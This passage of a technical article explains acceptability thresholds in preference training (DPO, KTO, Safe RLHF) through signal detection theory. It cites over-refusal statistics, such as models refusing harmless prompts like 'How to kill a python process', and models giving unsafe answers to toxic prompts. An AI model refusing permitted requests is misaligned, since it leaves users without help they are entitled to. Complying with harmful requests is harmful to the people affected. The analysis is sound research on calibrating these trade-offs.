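# Where the acceptability threshold sits in classification-based preference training

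## Background: preference training as classification, and the two ways to refuse wrongly

Preference training adjusts a language model according to people's judgements of its answers, making some answers more likely and others less likely. By this stage the model has already learned to predict text and, usually, to follow instructions. Several common methods use the mathematics of a classifier, which scores each item and sorts it by which side of a dividing line the score falls on. In some methods the item is a comparison between two answers. In others it is a single answer that somebody has marked good or bad, and the loss (the quantity that training reduces) must then include an acceptability threshold, the score at which an answer starts to count as good. A default value, a running average or the mix of the training data often sets this threshold, without anyone having decided what is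 acceptable.

Users notice thresholds mostly through refusals. A model can refuse a harmless request or comply with a harmful one, and making it stricter across the board means it complies with fewer harmful requests but refuses more harmless ones. Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1950s with observers who had to report faint signals. They addressed it with signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer tells two kinds of case apart from how much evidence the observer wants before saying yes. A plain error rate mixes the two. The theory applies to refusals with little change, but it describes a line between requests, whereas the acceptability threshold is a line between outputs, and the connection between them needs explaining.

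### The model in training and the copy beside it

The policy is the language model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y. The reference model is a frozen copy of the same network, normally taken at the end of supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. Its probabilities are written π_ref(y|x).

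Feedback can be paired or unpaired. Paired feedback records which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. Unpaired feedback records a verdict on a single answer, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that unpaired feedback is more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect. The paper also converts n pairs into 2n single verdicts by marking each winner desirable and each loser undesirable. Single verdicts generally can't be converted into pairs, because verdicts on answers to different prompts contain no comparison.

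The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes paired feedback and proceeds in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores outputs so that the preferred ones tend to score higher. Then they adjust the policy to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's own outputs and measures how far the policy has drifted. The penalty has a practical purpose: a policy that chases reward alone may stop writing grammatical text. The coefficient β is a positive number that the developer picks, and a larger β makes drift more expensive.

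### The implicit reward and the DPO loss

For any given reward r(x, y), the policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy, in other words, takes the reference model's probability for each output, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescales. Z(x) does the rescaling. It is a sum over every possible output to the prompt, which nobody can compute in practice, but it depends on the prompt alone. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

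r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method of that name (DPO), is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" because of this equation. The first term on the right needs only two probabilities, both easy to obtain. This term is the implicit reward, the score that a preference loss assigns to an output, and the rest of the subject depends on it.

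With β = 0.1, an output twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model has an implicit reward of 0.07, and one a hundred times as likely has 0.46. Small changes add up over a long answer, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word pieces a model writes in). If each of 200 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the answer's implicit reward is 0.98. When training starts from the reference model, every output initially has an implicit reward of exactly zero, whether it is good or bad.

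To turn scores into predictions about people, DPO borrows the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It puts the probability that a person prefers answer y_w to answer y_l at σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What is left is a loss in the implicit rewards alone:

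DPO loss = −log σ(implicit reward of the preferred answer − implicit reward of the rejected one)

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) goes through the same steps and stresses the practical gain of needing neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

The loss has the same form as in logistic regression, where a score passes through σ to become a predicted probability and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Here the score is the difference between two implicit rewards, and the event is "the first answer won". A neural network produces the score, instead of a weighted sum of a few measurements. The model has no intercept, the constant that ordinarily lets a regression shift its dividing line. Swapping the two answers flips both the sign of the difference and the label, so the line between "first is better" and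 "second is better" must be at a difference of zero, and there is no threshold to set.

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so it leaves their level undetermined. Suppose a preferred answer has an implicit reward of 0.5 and a rejected one has −0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability is σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If both rewards fall by 2.5, to −2 and −3, the loss is still 0.31, even though the policy is now much less likely than the reference model to write either answer, including the preferred one.

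### When each answer stands alone

An unpaired loss has no second answer to subtract. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, describe the simplest version: a classifier that maps thumbs-up answers to 1 and thumbs-down answers to 0, and whose logit (the score that goes into σ) is the implicit reward. With an acceptability threshold written in explicitly, the two halves of the loss are

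for a good answer: −log σ(implicit reward − threshold)

for a bad answer: −log σ(threshold − implicit reward)

and the plain classifier has the threshold at zero. KTO and Jung and colleagues' own method, BCO, put other quantities there.

With a threshold of zero and rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, each answer in the previous example's pair has a loss of 0.47, for a total of 0.95. With rewards of −2 and −3, the bad answer's loss is only 0.05, but the good answer's is 2.13 because its reward is below the threshold. The total now depends on the rewards themselves as well as the gap between them. Both totals exceed the DPO loss of 0.31. Jung and colleagues proved that, with the threshold at zero, the single-answer loss is always an upper bound on the DPO loss, so a policy that makes the single-answer loss low enough must also rank the pairs well.

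The threshold is a point on the implicit reward scale, where an output scores zero if the policy is exactly as likely to write it as the reference model is. The score measures change from the reference model and gives no direct information about quality. At the training optimum, the implicit reward equals the true reward minus β log Z(x), as Ethayarajh and colleagues write out, and β log Z(x) varies from prompt to prompt. Two equally good answers to different prompts can therefore score differently. This is a problem for a loss with one threshold for all prompts, but not for DPO, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

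### Over-refusal and under-refusal

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a Python program that could be misread as a question about killing a snake. According to the paper, when a developer strengthens safety training so that the model rejects more toxic prompts, the model also rejects more harmless prompts that resemble them. Under-refusal is compliance with a harmful request.

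Neither rate reveals much without the other. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both in 21 models with publicly available weights. Some of their results on OR-Bench, a benchmark whose harmless prompts superficially resemble unsafe ones, look like this:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
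| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama hardly ever produces anything unsafe, but it refuses one in nine harmless prompts. One of these asked for guidance in creating a site for debatable content "with a focus on freedom of speech". DeepSeek shows the opposite pattern, almost never refusing a harmless prompt but giving unsafe answers to three in ten toxic ones. Airavata makes both kinds of error more often than Llama, which a difference in strictness alone can't explain. Qwen has low rates of both.

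Across all 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two error rates (r = −0.03), and they describe the two failures as largely independent. That holds when comparing models, but within a single model the two rates are closely linked, and signal detection theory explains why.

### Signal detection theory, with refusal as the "yes"

Signal detection theory assumes that each case produces evidence in the form of a single number, and that the decision maker says yes when the number exceeds a criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, illustrate it with a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in any child who scores 10 or more on a behaviour checklist. The checklist score is the evidence and 10 is the criterion. Usually only the decision maker has access to the evidence, such as a witness's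 feeling that a face is familiar. Evidence is also noisy. Some children with the disorder score 8 and some without it score 12, so any criterion in the range where the two groups overlap produces errors of both kinds.

Applied to refusals, a harmful request is the signal and refusing is the "yes". Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use exactly this mapping for 13 models. A case then has four possible outcomes:

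| Request | Response | Name in detection theory | Label the response would deserve in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | Hit | Good |
| Harmful | Complies | Miss (under-refusal) | Bad |
| Harmless | Refuses | False alarm (over-refusal) | Bad |
| Harmless | Complies | Correct rejection | Good |

The last two columns are easy to confuse because the two literatures use "positive" differently. A positive example in the training losses is a good output, while a positive response in the detection analysis is a refusal. If a model refuses to help with the Python process, that refusal is therefore a negative example in training but a positive response in the detection analysis. The term "correct rejection" is even more confusing, because it means that the model answered helpfully and did not refuse.

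Two rates summarize the table. The hit rate H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The miss rate is 1 − H. The pair (F, H) is the model's operating point. Researchers differ on how to count replies that neither refuse nor plainly comply. Gupta and Tanwisuth count a clarifying question or limited, safe help as a non-refusal. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts indirect refusals together with direct ones.

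From H and F the theory extracts its two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion and returns the point on the normal distribution (the bell curve) that has that proportion of the curve to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the mean, with negative values below the mean. Half the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) ≈ 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) ≈ −1.

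The formulas can be derived by assuming that the evidence of harm follows two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless requests and another, further to the right, for harmful ones. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. If zero is halfway between the peaks, the criterion c is the point on this scale beyond which the model refuses. The harmful peak is at d′/2, so the criterion lies d′/2 − c standard deviations below it, and z(H) = d′/2 − c. The harmless peak is at −d′/2, so z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives z(H) − z(F) = d′, and adding them gives z(H) + z(F) = −2c.

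A d′ of zero means that the model refuses harmful and harmless requests at equal rates, so it does not distinguish them. The criterion c, which the study of blank images calls the refusal threshold, is zero when the line sits at the crossing point. A lower c means more refusals of every kind. A strict model therefore has a low c, because it needs little evidence of harm before it refuses. Detection theorists call a low criterion "liberal" because the observer says yes freely, and Gupta and Tanwisuth accordingly describe a model that refuses more as having a more liberal refusal criterion. Al Hasan and Biswas, however, call models that refuse a lot "conservative". The terms "stricter" and "more lenient" are less likely to be misread.

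Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, uses two imaginary people to show why percentages of correct answers mislead. Each studies 25 faces and then sorts them from 25 new ones. The first calls 84% of the old faces "old" and 16% of the new ones "old", for 84% correct overall. The second calls 98% of the old faces "old" but also half of the new ones, for 74% correct. Their sensitivity is the same, with d′ about 2 for both, but the second person says "old" more readily, with a criterion c of −1 compared with 0 for the first. Equal accuracy can also hide opposite habits, as Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* when two language models had to decide whether a question called for an outside tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it most of the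 time.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that in 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America complained that radiologists were reading the same X-rays differently. They disagreed partly because they used different criteria, so training them to see tumours better would not have made them agree. Radiologists instead adopted the practice of reading all the images with a low criterion, then rereading the suspicious ones with a high criterion.

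The four models in the earlier table can now be placed roughly on the same scale. The calculation has to count every safe reply to a toxic prompt as a refusal, which makes models that answer such prompts harmlessly look better than they are. Llama-3-8B then has a d′ of about 4.0 and a c of −0.8, while DeepSeek-R1-7B has 3.3 and 1.1, so the two differ moderately in sensitivity and greatly in strictness. Qwen's d′ is above 5, but Airavata's is only about 1.4, so Airavata's main problem is that it cannot tell the prompts apart. Differences in both threshold and sensitivity could help explain the near-zero correlation between over-refusal and under-refusal across the 21 models. If models differed only in their thresholds, those with more over-refusal would have less under-refusal. If they differed only in sensitivity, the two errors would rise and fall together. When models differ in both, these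 effects can nearly cancel.

All of this depends on the assumption that the two curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that when this assumption fails, d′ changes with the criterion even though the overlap between the curves does not, and a single pair of rates cannot show whether the assumption holds.

Signal detection theory has a counterpart to paired feedback in the forced-choice task, where the observer gets a signal and a non-signal together and has to pick the signal. The observer picks whichever produces more evidence, so no criterion is needed. Stanislaw and Todorov's conversion formula implies that an observer with d′ = 2 picks correctly about 92% of the time, however readily that observer says yes to single items. DPO differs from the single-answer losses in the same way, because it only has to order two answers, whereas they need a threshold to judge each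 answer alone.

### The best place for the cut-off

The best criterion depends on how common the two kinds of request are and on how bad each mistake is. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of a commuter who looks out of the window each morning and chooses between the car and the bicycle. Rain is the signal and driving is the "yes". The sky looks like a 60% chance of rain on average before a wet commute and a 40% chance before a dry one, with a standard deviation of 15 points in both cases. If it rains on half of all days and the two mistakes are equally bad, the commuter should drive whenever the sky looks like 50% or more. In a drier town where it rains one day in five, the threshold rises to about 66% because a grey sky is more often a false alarm there, even though the commuter is just as good at reading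 the sky.

The general rule follows from comparing two expected costs. Suppose a request has produced evidence x. Complying goes wrong if the request is harmful, so the expected cost of complying is proportional to the harmful share of requests, times the likelihood of x among harmful requests, times the cost of a miss. The expected cost of refusing is the same product for harmless requests and false refusals. Refusing is the better choice when the first product is larger, which is to say when x is more than k times as likely under "harmful" as under "harmless", with

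k = (harmless share / harmful share) × (cost of a false refusal / cost of a missed harmful request)

"Cost" here means the full difference in payoff between getting a case right and getting it wrong. The equation of Lynn and colleagues has a separate payoff for each of the four outcomes, so the cost of a false refusal is the value of helping a harmless user minus the value of turning that user away. Detection texts write β for this likelihood-ratio cut-off, which is unrelated to the β of preference training.

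For two equal bell curves the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at any point is simply d′ times the distance from the crossing point. Setting that equal to ln(k) gives the best criterion:

c = ln(k) / d′

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) gives this formula with both base rates and payoffs. When the two errors are equally bad, the formula depends only on the base rates and matches the version in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*.

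Take a model with d′ = 2. If k = 1, the best criterion is zero, and the model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. Suppose instead that 1% of requests are harmful and that answering a harmful request is ten times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Then k = 99 × 1/10 = 9.9, and the best criterion is c = ln(9.9) / 2 = 1.15. At that criterion, the model refuses only 44% of harmful requests and 1.6% of harmless ones. If d′ were 3 and k stayed the same, the best criterion would be 0.76, and the model would refuse 77% of harmful requests and 1.2% of harmless ones.

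The table below counts the errors in 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, with a false refusal costing 1 and a miss 10.

| d′ | c | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Total cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 16 | 1,571 | 1,730 |
| 2 | 1.15 (best) | 56 | 158 | 720 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 661 | 730 |
| 3 | 0.76 (best) | 23 | 117 | 350 |

By this calculation, a model that never refused would incur a penalty of 1,000, so the less sensitive model with its threshold at the midpoint does worse than no refusals at all. Moving the threshold to the best position more than halves the penalty without improving the model's ability to recognise harm. This helps about as much as raising d′ from 2 to 3 and leaving the threshold at the midpoint.

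Many people would reasonably object to the second row, where the "best" model answers 56 of 100 harmful requests, but their objection is to the assumption that a miss is ten times as bad as a false refusal. Anyone who thinks the midpoint is the right threshold when 1% of requests are harmful must think a miss is 99 times as bad. For some harms, that is surely an underestimate. The formula cannot determine this ratio, but it makes the ratio explicit, which a default setting does not.

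The two best criteria in the table, 1.15 and 0.76, come from the same k, so two models can differ in c even when they weigh the errors the same way. When sensitivities differ, Locke and Robinson recommend comparing the product c × d′, which equals ln(k). *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) examines why models trained on correct safety labels still reject harmless queries. Overlap in the evidence is enough to cause some of these refusals. In the example, with d′ = 2 and the best possible criterion, 158 harmless users are still refused, even if every label is correct. Overlap sets no lower limit on over-refusal alone, since a model can always refuse less, but below that point the harm from extra misses outweighs the benefit of the extra help.

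The formula describes an ideal decision maker, and people consistently shift their criterion less than the ideal. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment in which listeners told a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for correctly naming the high tone. At the observed sensitivity of about 3.5, the ideal criterion was −0.4. Listeners without symptoms of anxiety or low mood averaged −0.13, a third of the way from zero to the ideal, and those with symptoms averaged 0.05, slightly on the wrong side of zero. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (2026) tested criterion shifts under five conditions, with about 200 people in the analysis of each. In all five, people shifted their criteria, but by less than would have earned them the most.

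## What the labels say about acceptability: better, good enough, or neither

The calculations so far depend on knowing which requests are harmful and which answers are good. Preference training often starts with less information. The standard research datasets record which of two answers a person preferred, so a comparison between two excellent answers looks the same as one between two useless answers.

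Suppose a language model gives two answers to each of two prompts. One prompt asks for the safe dose of a medicine for a small child, and both answers are wrong, one more dangerously than the other. The other prompt asks for a birthday poem, and both poems are good. On a reward scale where zero means "just good enough", the dosage answers score −1 and −2, and the poems score 2 and 1. The scores in each pair differ by 1, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that σ(1) = 73% of people will prefer the better answer in both cases. A dataset of such comparisons therefore doesn't record that the poems are fine and the dosage answers are dangerous.

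### Why comparisons fix no line

Subtracting 3 from the rewards of both poems turns them into the rewards of the dosage answers, and no predicted preference changes. More generally, let h(x) be any quantity that depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Adding it to every reward leaves the preference probability as it was:

σ([r(x, y_w) + h(x)] − [r(x, y_l) + h(x)]) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

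The best policy stays the same too. Adding h(x) multiplies both the numerator of its formula and the sum Z(x) by exp(h(x)/β), so the factor cancels. Collecting more comparisons cannot distinguish the two sets of rewards, because every possible comparison has the same probability under both. Since h(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, each prompt is missing its own constant, and a single correction for the whole dataset would not supply them all.

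None of this matters to a developer who only wants to rank answers to the same prompt. It matters as soon as somebody asks how good an answer is. KTO asks that question, because it borrows from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice, the idea that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point z0. With β included in the reward, the value that KTO assigns to an output is

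value = σ(reward − βz0)

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.2) that two reward functions can induce the same best policy and the same preference probabilities but different values. In the proof, h(x) is a nonzero constant. Because σ always increases, a positive constant raises the value of every output and a negative one lowers it. With the reference point at zero, the two poems have values of 0.88 and 0.73. After the subtraction, the values are 0.27 and 0.12, but people's choices between the poems stay the same.

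The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the reference point stays fixed when the rewards change. If the reference point were the average reward of some set of answers to the same prompt, adding h(x) to every reward would shift the average by the same amount, and the values would not change. The theorem therefore shows that pairs cannot determine value relative to an outside standard, but it leaves open where such a standard could come from. The implicit reward cannot supply it either, because adding h(x) to the true reward also adds h(x) to β log Z(x), the gap between the two rewards at the optimum, so the implicit reward stays the same.

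Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the theorem may help explain a difference between human and automated judges. In 214 comparisons per method, people preferred the KTO model's answer to the dataset's own answer 72.9% of the time, and the DPO model's answer 62.1% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, a gap about half as wide. These results support the explanation only weakly, because the human judges were again choosing the better of two answers and could not report that neither was good enough.

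### Splitting pairs and cutting scores

KTO converts each preference pair by labeling the winner good and the loser bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this "a naive assumption" made for simplicity, and they expect a more careful conversion to work better. It assumes that the acceptability threshold falls between the two answers in every pair. For the two example prompts, it labels the less dangerous dosage answer good, although that answer is below the "good enough" line, and the second poem bad, although the poem is above the line.

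The same pairs do less damage in DPO. DPO has to widen the gap between the two dosage answers, which it can do by making both less likely, the worse one more so. A loss that scores each answer separately can only reduce its penalty on a "good" answer by raising that answer's implicit reward, so it pushes the model towards giving a wrong dose.

How often pairs straddle the line depends on the prompts and the answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, had 20 Malaysian participants judge each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people per prompt. Participants could accept all three answers or none. They accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated. On 85 of the 107 prompts at least two answers won a majority, on 21 prompts exactly one did, and on one prompt none did. The paper's counts for each answer position imply that all three answers won a majority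 on 41 prompts. The three answers to each prompt form three pairs, which gives 321 pairs in all:

| Majority verdicts on the two answers | Pairs | Effect of marking the winner good and the loser bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both acceptable | 167 (52%) | An acceptable answer becomes "bad" |
| One acceptable, one not | 130 (40%) | Both labels are right if the acceptable answer wins |
| Neither acceptable | 24 (7%) | An unacceptable answer becomes "good" |

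Splitting a pair from this dataset would produce a wrong label more than half the time. Chua and colleagues chose value-laden prompts on which Malaysians of different backgrounds might defend different answers, so pairs with two acceptable answers are probably more common than usual.

Other collections contain more pairs in which both answers are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies votes in which people see answers from two models and may pick a winner, declare a tie or vote "both are bad". Voters called both answers bad in 17.0% of votes and declared a tie in 18.7%, so more than a third of the votes named no winner. If voters had been forced to choose, one answer from each "both are bad" pair would have become a "good" example for KTO.

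Even so, KTO trained on split pairs matched or outperformed DPO in most of the KTO paper's tests, which suggests that many of these wrong labels are harmless. If a model can only choose between two bad answers, making the less bad one more likely is still an improvement. But those tests measured win rates and benchmark accuracy, and a model could do well on them even with its threshold in the wrong place.

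Scores contain more information than pairs, but turning them into labels requires choosing a threshold. Ethayarajh and colleagues propose treating answers above some threshold as desirable and those below it as undesirable, with more weight on extreme scores. Jung and colleagues tested BCO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored answers, and counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. An answer with a score of 4 thus got the same label as one with a score of 1, though it would have been a thumbs-up if the threshold had been 4. For answers by GPT-3.5-turbo, the threshold of 5 gave a fairly even mix of labels on conversational tasks and far fewer thumbs-up on question-answering tasks. The model may have been worse at question answering, or a score of 5 may be harder to earn on a short factual question than on an open-ended one, and the labels are consistent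 with both explanations.

### Ties

Allowing ties might seem to solve the problem, since a rater who sees two hopeless answers no longer has to reward one of them. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use a 1967 extension of the Bradley–Terry model with a parameter θ of at least 1 that sets how readily people declare a tie. If Δ is the difference between the two rewards, their formula for a tie simplifies to

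P(tie) = (θ² − 1) / [(1 + θe^Δ)(1 + θe^−Δ)]

The probability of a tie depends on the two answers only through Δ, the difference between their scores. With θ = 2, two equally good answers tie a third of the time, and so do two equally bad ones. A tie therefore shows that the answers are close in quality, but not whether they are good enough.

Ties do improve the measurement of differences. Liu and colleagues proved that if people who would declare a tie must pick a winner at random, a Bradley–Terry model underestimates how strongly people prefer the better answer, by up to log[(1 + θ²) / 2θ]. For θ = 5 that is 0.96, about as much as the difference between the two poems. Correcting for this bias raised a small DPO model's accuracy on held-out preferences from 53% to 60%. The researchers had no human data with ties, so in a further experiment they used two language models to label whether pairs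 of answers were "equally good". Qwen2-72B labelled 3,553 pairs as equally good, and Llama-3-70B labelled 847 from the same dataset.

People may also have several reasons for declaring a tie. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports that the difficulty and subjectivity of the question predict draws between chatbots better than the closeness of the two models' ratings does. On an easy question both models succeed, and on a factual one both may give the same answer. A separate "both are bad" button provides the information that a tie lacks, because a person who presses it is judging the answers against a standard outside the pair.

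### Letting raters reject every answer

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, build a reward model around such a button. A rater sees one or more answers and either picks the best or rejects them all. Economists call rejecting them all an outside option, like a shopper leaving without buying anything. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, included the label "Neither response is valid", but according to Rho and Lee its developers used it only to remove those pairs.

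The model assumes that a rater's liking for each answer is its reward plus random noise, and that rejection has a reward of its own, C(x), plus noise. The rater takes whichever option comes out highest. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve, standard in models of choice), the probabilities have a simple form. Writing R_i for the reward of answer i minus C(x):

P(pick answer i) = exp(R_i) / (1 + Σ_j exp(R_j))

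P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(R_j))

Dividing the first by the second and taking logarithms gives

R_i = log [P(pick answer i) / P(reject all)]

The reward is now the log-odds of picking the answer against rejecting everything. It is positive when people pick the answer more often than they reject the whole set, and zero is the acceptability line. Adding h(x) to the answers alone would change the rejection rate, so the data can reveal it. Adding h(x) to the answers and to C(x) changes no choices, but it also cancels out of R. The two example prompts no longer look alike:

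| Prompt | Pick the better answer | Pick the worse answer | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine dose (−1 and −2) | 24% | 9% | 67% |
| Birthday poem (2 and 1) | 67% | 24% | 9% |

In both rows, 73% of the raters who pick an answer pick the better one, as in the comparison data. The two prompts differ in the rejection column.

C(x) is the rater's standard for that prompt. Rho and Lee do not estimate it separately, because the data determine R directly, but they expect it to be higher for a factual question that demands precision than for a creative request where small errors do no harm. Two answers to different prompts can therefore both have R = 0, meaning each is just good enough for its prompt, without being equally good in any other sense. The zero point also depends on who the raters are and how often the training data contain rejections, so resampling the data to balance the classes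 would move it.

The formula treats the noise on different answers as independent, which is a weakness because answers from one model are often near-copies. Suppose a rater sees two identical answers that are exactly good enough, and so rejects both half the time and picks each a quarter of the time. The formula would give each answer R = log(0.25 / 0.5) = −0.69, although its true value is zero. Rho and Lee consider independence a tolerable approximation for a fixed prompt and say that tasks with correlated answers need a richer model.

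The experiment used simulated raters. A small Gemma model, trained to write positive film reviews, wrote two continuations for the opening of each of 12,000 negative reviews. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1, and the outside option scored 0. The simulated rater chose the option with the highest score after random noise was added. The reward model learned from 10,000 of these choices. The standard was zero for every prompt, so the experiment did not test whether the method can learn a standard that varies by prompt, which is one of its main attractions.

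Rho and Lee did show what can go wrong without an absolute threshold. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and a reward model selects the highest-scoring one. Rho and Lee counted the cases where the reward model rated the winner acceptable and the classifier did not. These failures rose from 104 with a single answer to 210 with 32, even though the average quality of the winners improved. On a hard prompt nearly all the candidates are bad, and each extra one is another chance for the reward model to mistakenly score a bad answer above zero.

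The remedy is to raise the threshold as the number of candidates grows. Let F(t) be the share of answers to hard prompts whose estimated reward is at most t. The best of N independent answers falls below t with probability F(t)^N, so Rho and Lee choose the t for which F(t)^N equals F(0), the probability that a single answer falls below zero. This gives thresholds of 0.26 for 4 candidates, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32. Their "guardrail" generates 16 answers, stops if the best one clears the first threshold, and otherwise generates 16 more and applies the next. It cut failures by 70%, from 210 to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

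The full counts make this look less impressive:

| Method | Acceptable, passed | Acceptable, rejected | Unacceptable, passed | Unacceptable, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, line at zero | 1,539 | 74 | 210 | 177 |
| Guardrail, two rounds of 16 | 1,053 | 548 | 63 | 336 |

Rejections of acceptable answers rose more than sevenfold. If an unacceptable answer is the signal and rejection is the "yes" response, d′ falls from about 1.6 to 1.4 and the criterion from 0.9 to −0.3. The guardrail is therefore much stricter but no better at telling good answers from bad. It removes 147 bad answers but also 474 good ones, which is worthwhile only if letting a bad answer through is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as withholding a good one, as may well be the case in a medical service. The outside option gave the developers a threshold they could adjust deliberately, but the reward model's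 accuracy still limited what they could gain by adjusting it.

### Adding safe and unsafe labels to comparisons

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sets the acceptability threshold with a second kind of label. Crowdworkers first marked each answer safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Both answers in a pair could be safe, or both unsafe. For the question "How to become a serial killer", a refusal ranks higher than a detailed reply on harmlessness but lower on helpfulness.

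The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness data train a cost model C, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. For a pair in which y_1 is the more harmful answer, its loss is

−log σ(C(y_1) − C(y_2)) − log σ(s_1 C(y_1)) − log σ(s_2 C(y_2))

where s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual comparison. The other two terms penalise unsafe answers with negative costs and safe answers with positive ones, so the boundary sits at zero. Dai and colleagues describe these terms as comparisons too. They imagine a virtual answer y_0 exactly on the boundary, with a cost of zero, and treat the label "unsafe" as the verdict that an answer is more harmful than y_0. Nobody has to write y_0.

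This is close to the outside option, since both methods add an imaginary competitor that marks the acceptability threshold. In Rho and Lee's model, the threshold is whatever raters will accept for a given prompt, whereas Safe RLHF defines it for all prompts with a written list of harms. A written rule is easier to inspect and argue about, but it covers only safety, and a safe answer can still be useless.

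The cost model put 95.6% of test answers on the correct side of zero in the first of three training rounds, and 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two. The later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers, which probably made the task harder. Accuracy in ranking pairs stayed between 74% and 76%. When the researchers replaced the cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier, harmlessness improved much less, so the comparisons contributed something beyond the yes-or-no labels. The labels were also necessary, because training raises or lowers a safety penalty depending on whether the average cost is above the acceptability threshold.

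*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the comparison term forces one of two harmless answers to have a higher cost, and that k answers to a prompt yield k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels. It gives two examples of safe answers that the original cost model scored as unsafe. The forced ranking doesn't require either answer to be scored as unsafe, since costs of −1 and −2 satisfy the ranking and both labels. The loss also has two label terms for every comparison, so the comparisons don't outnumber the label terms. The objection is stronger as a point about information, since six answers yield 15 comparisons but the position of zero depends on only six judgements, which the loss repeats.

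*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2024) provides a larger dataset of this type, with safety labels for 265,000 answers, 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Minor harm is short-lived and people recover from it unaided, while severe harm may need a national or international response. The paper's cost model still reduces all of this to +1 or −1, which puts an insult and a catastrophe on the same side of the line without recording how far apart they are.

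### Raters have criteria of their own

A lenient rater and a strict one can agree on every comparison, because they can pick the better of two answers without deciding whether either is acceptable. When raters mark single answers "bad", the labels depend on both their sensitivity (how well they distinguish bad answers from acceptable ones) and their criterion (how bad an answer must be before they mark it "bad"). A model trained on these labels learns from both.

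*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for the use of remembered preferences, had two annotators mark every acceptable reply among four candidates. They agreed on 88% of the individual verdicts, but on the complete set of acceptable replies in only 62% of situations. At least one annotator rejected all four replies in 46 of 400 situations, and both did in 20 of those 46. So in more than half of the situations where one annotator rejected everything, the other found at least one reply acceptable.

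Automated raters differ even more. Ji and colleagues ran several moderation tools on their labelled answers, and the signal detection measures follow from the published rates:

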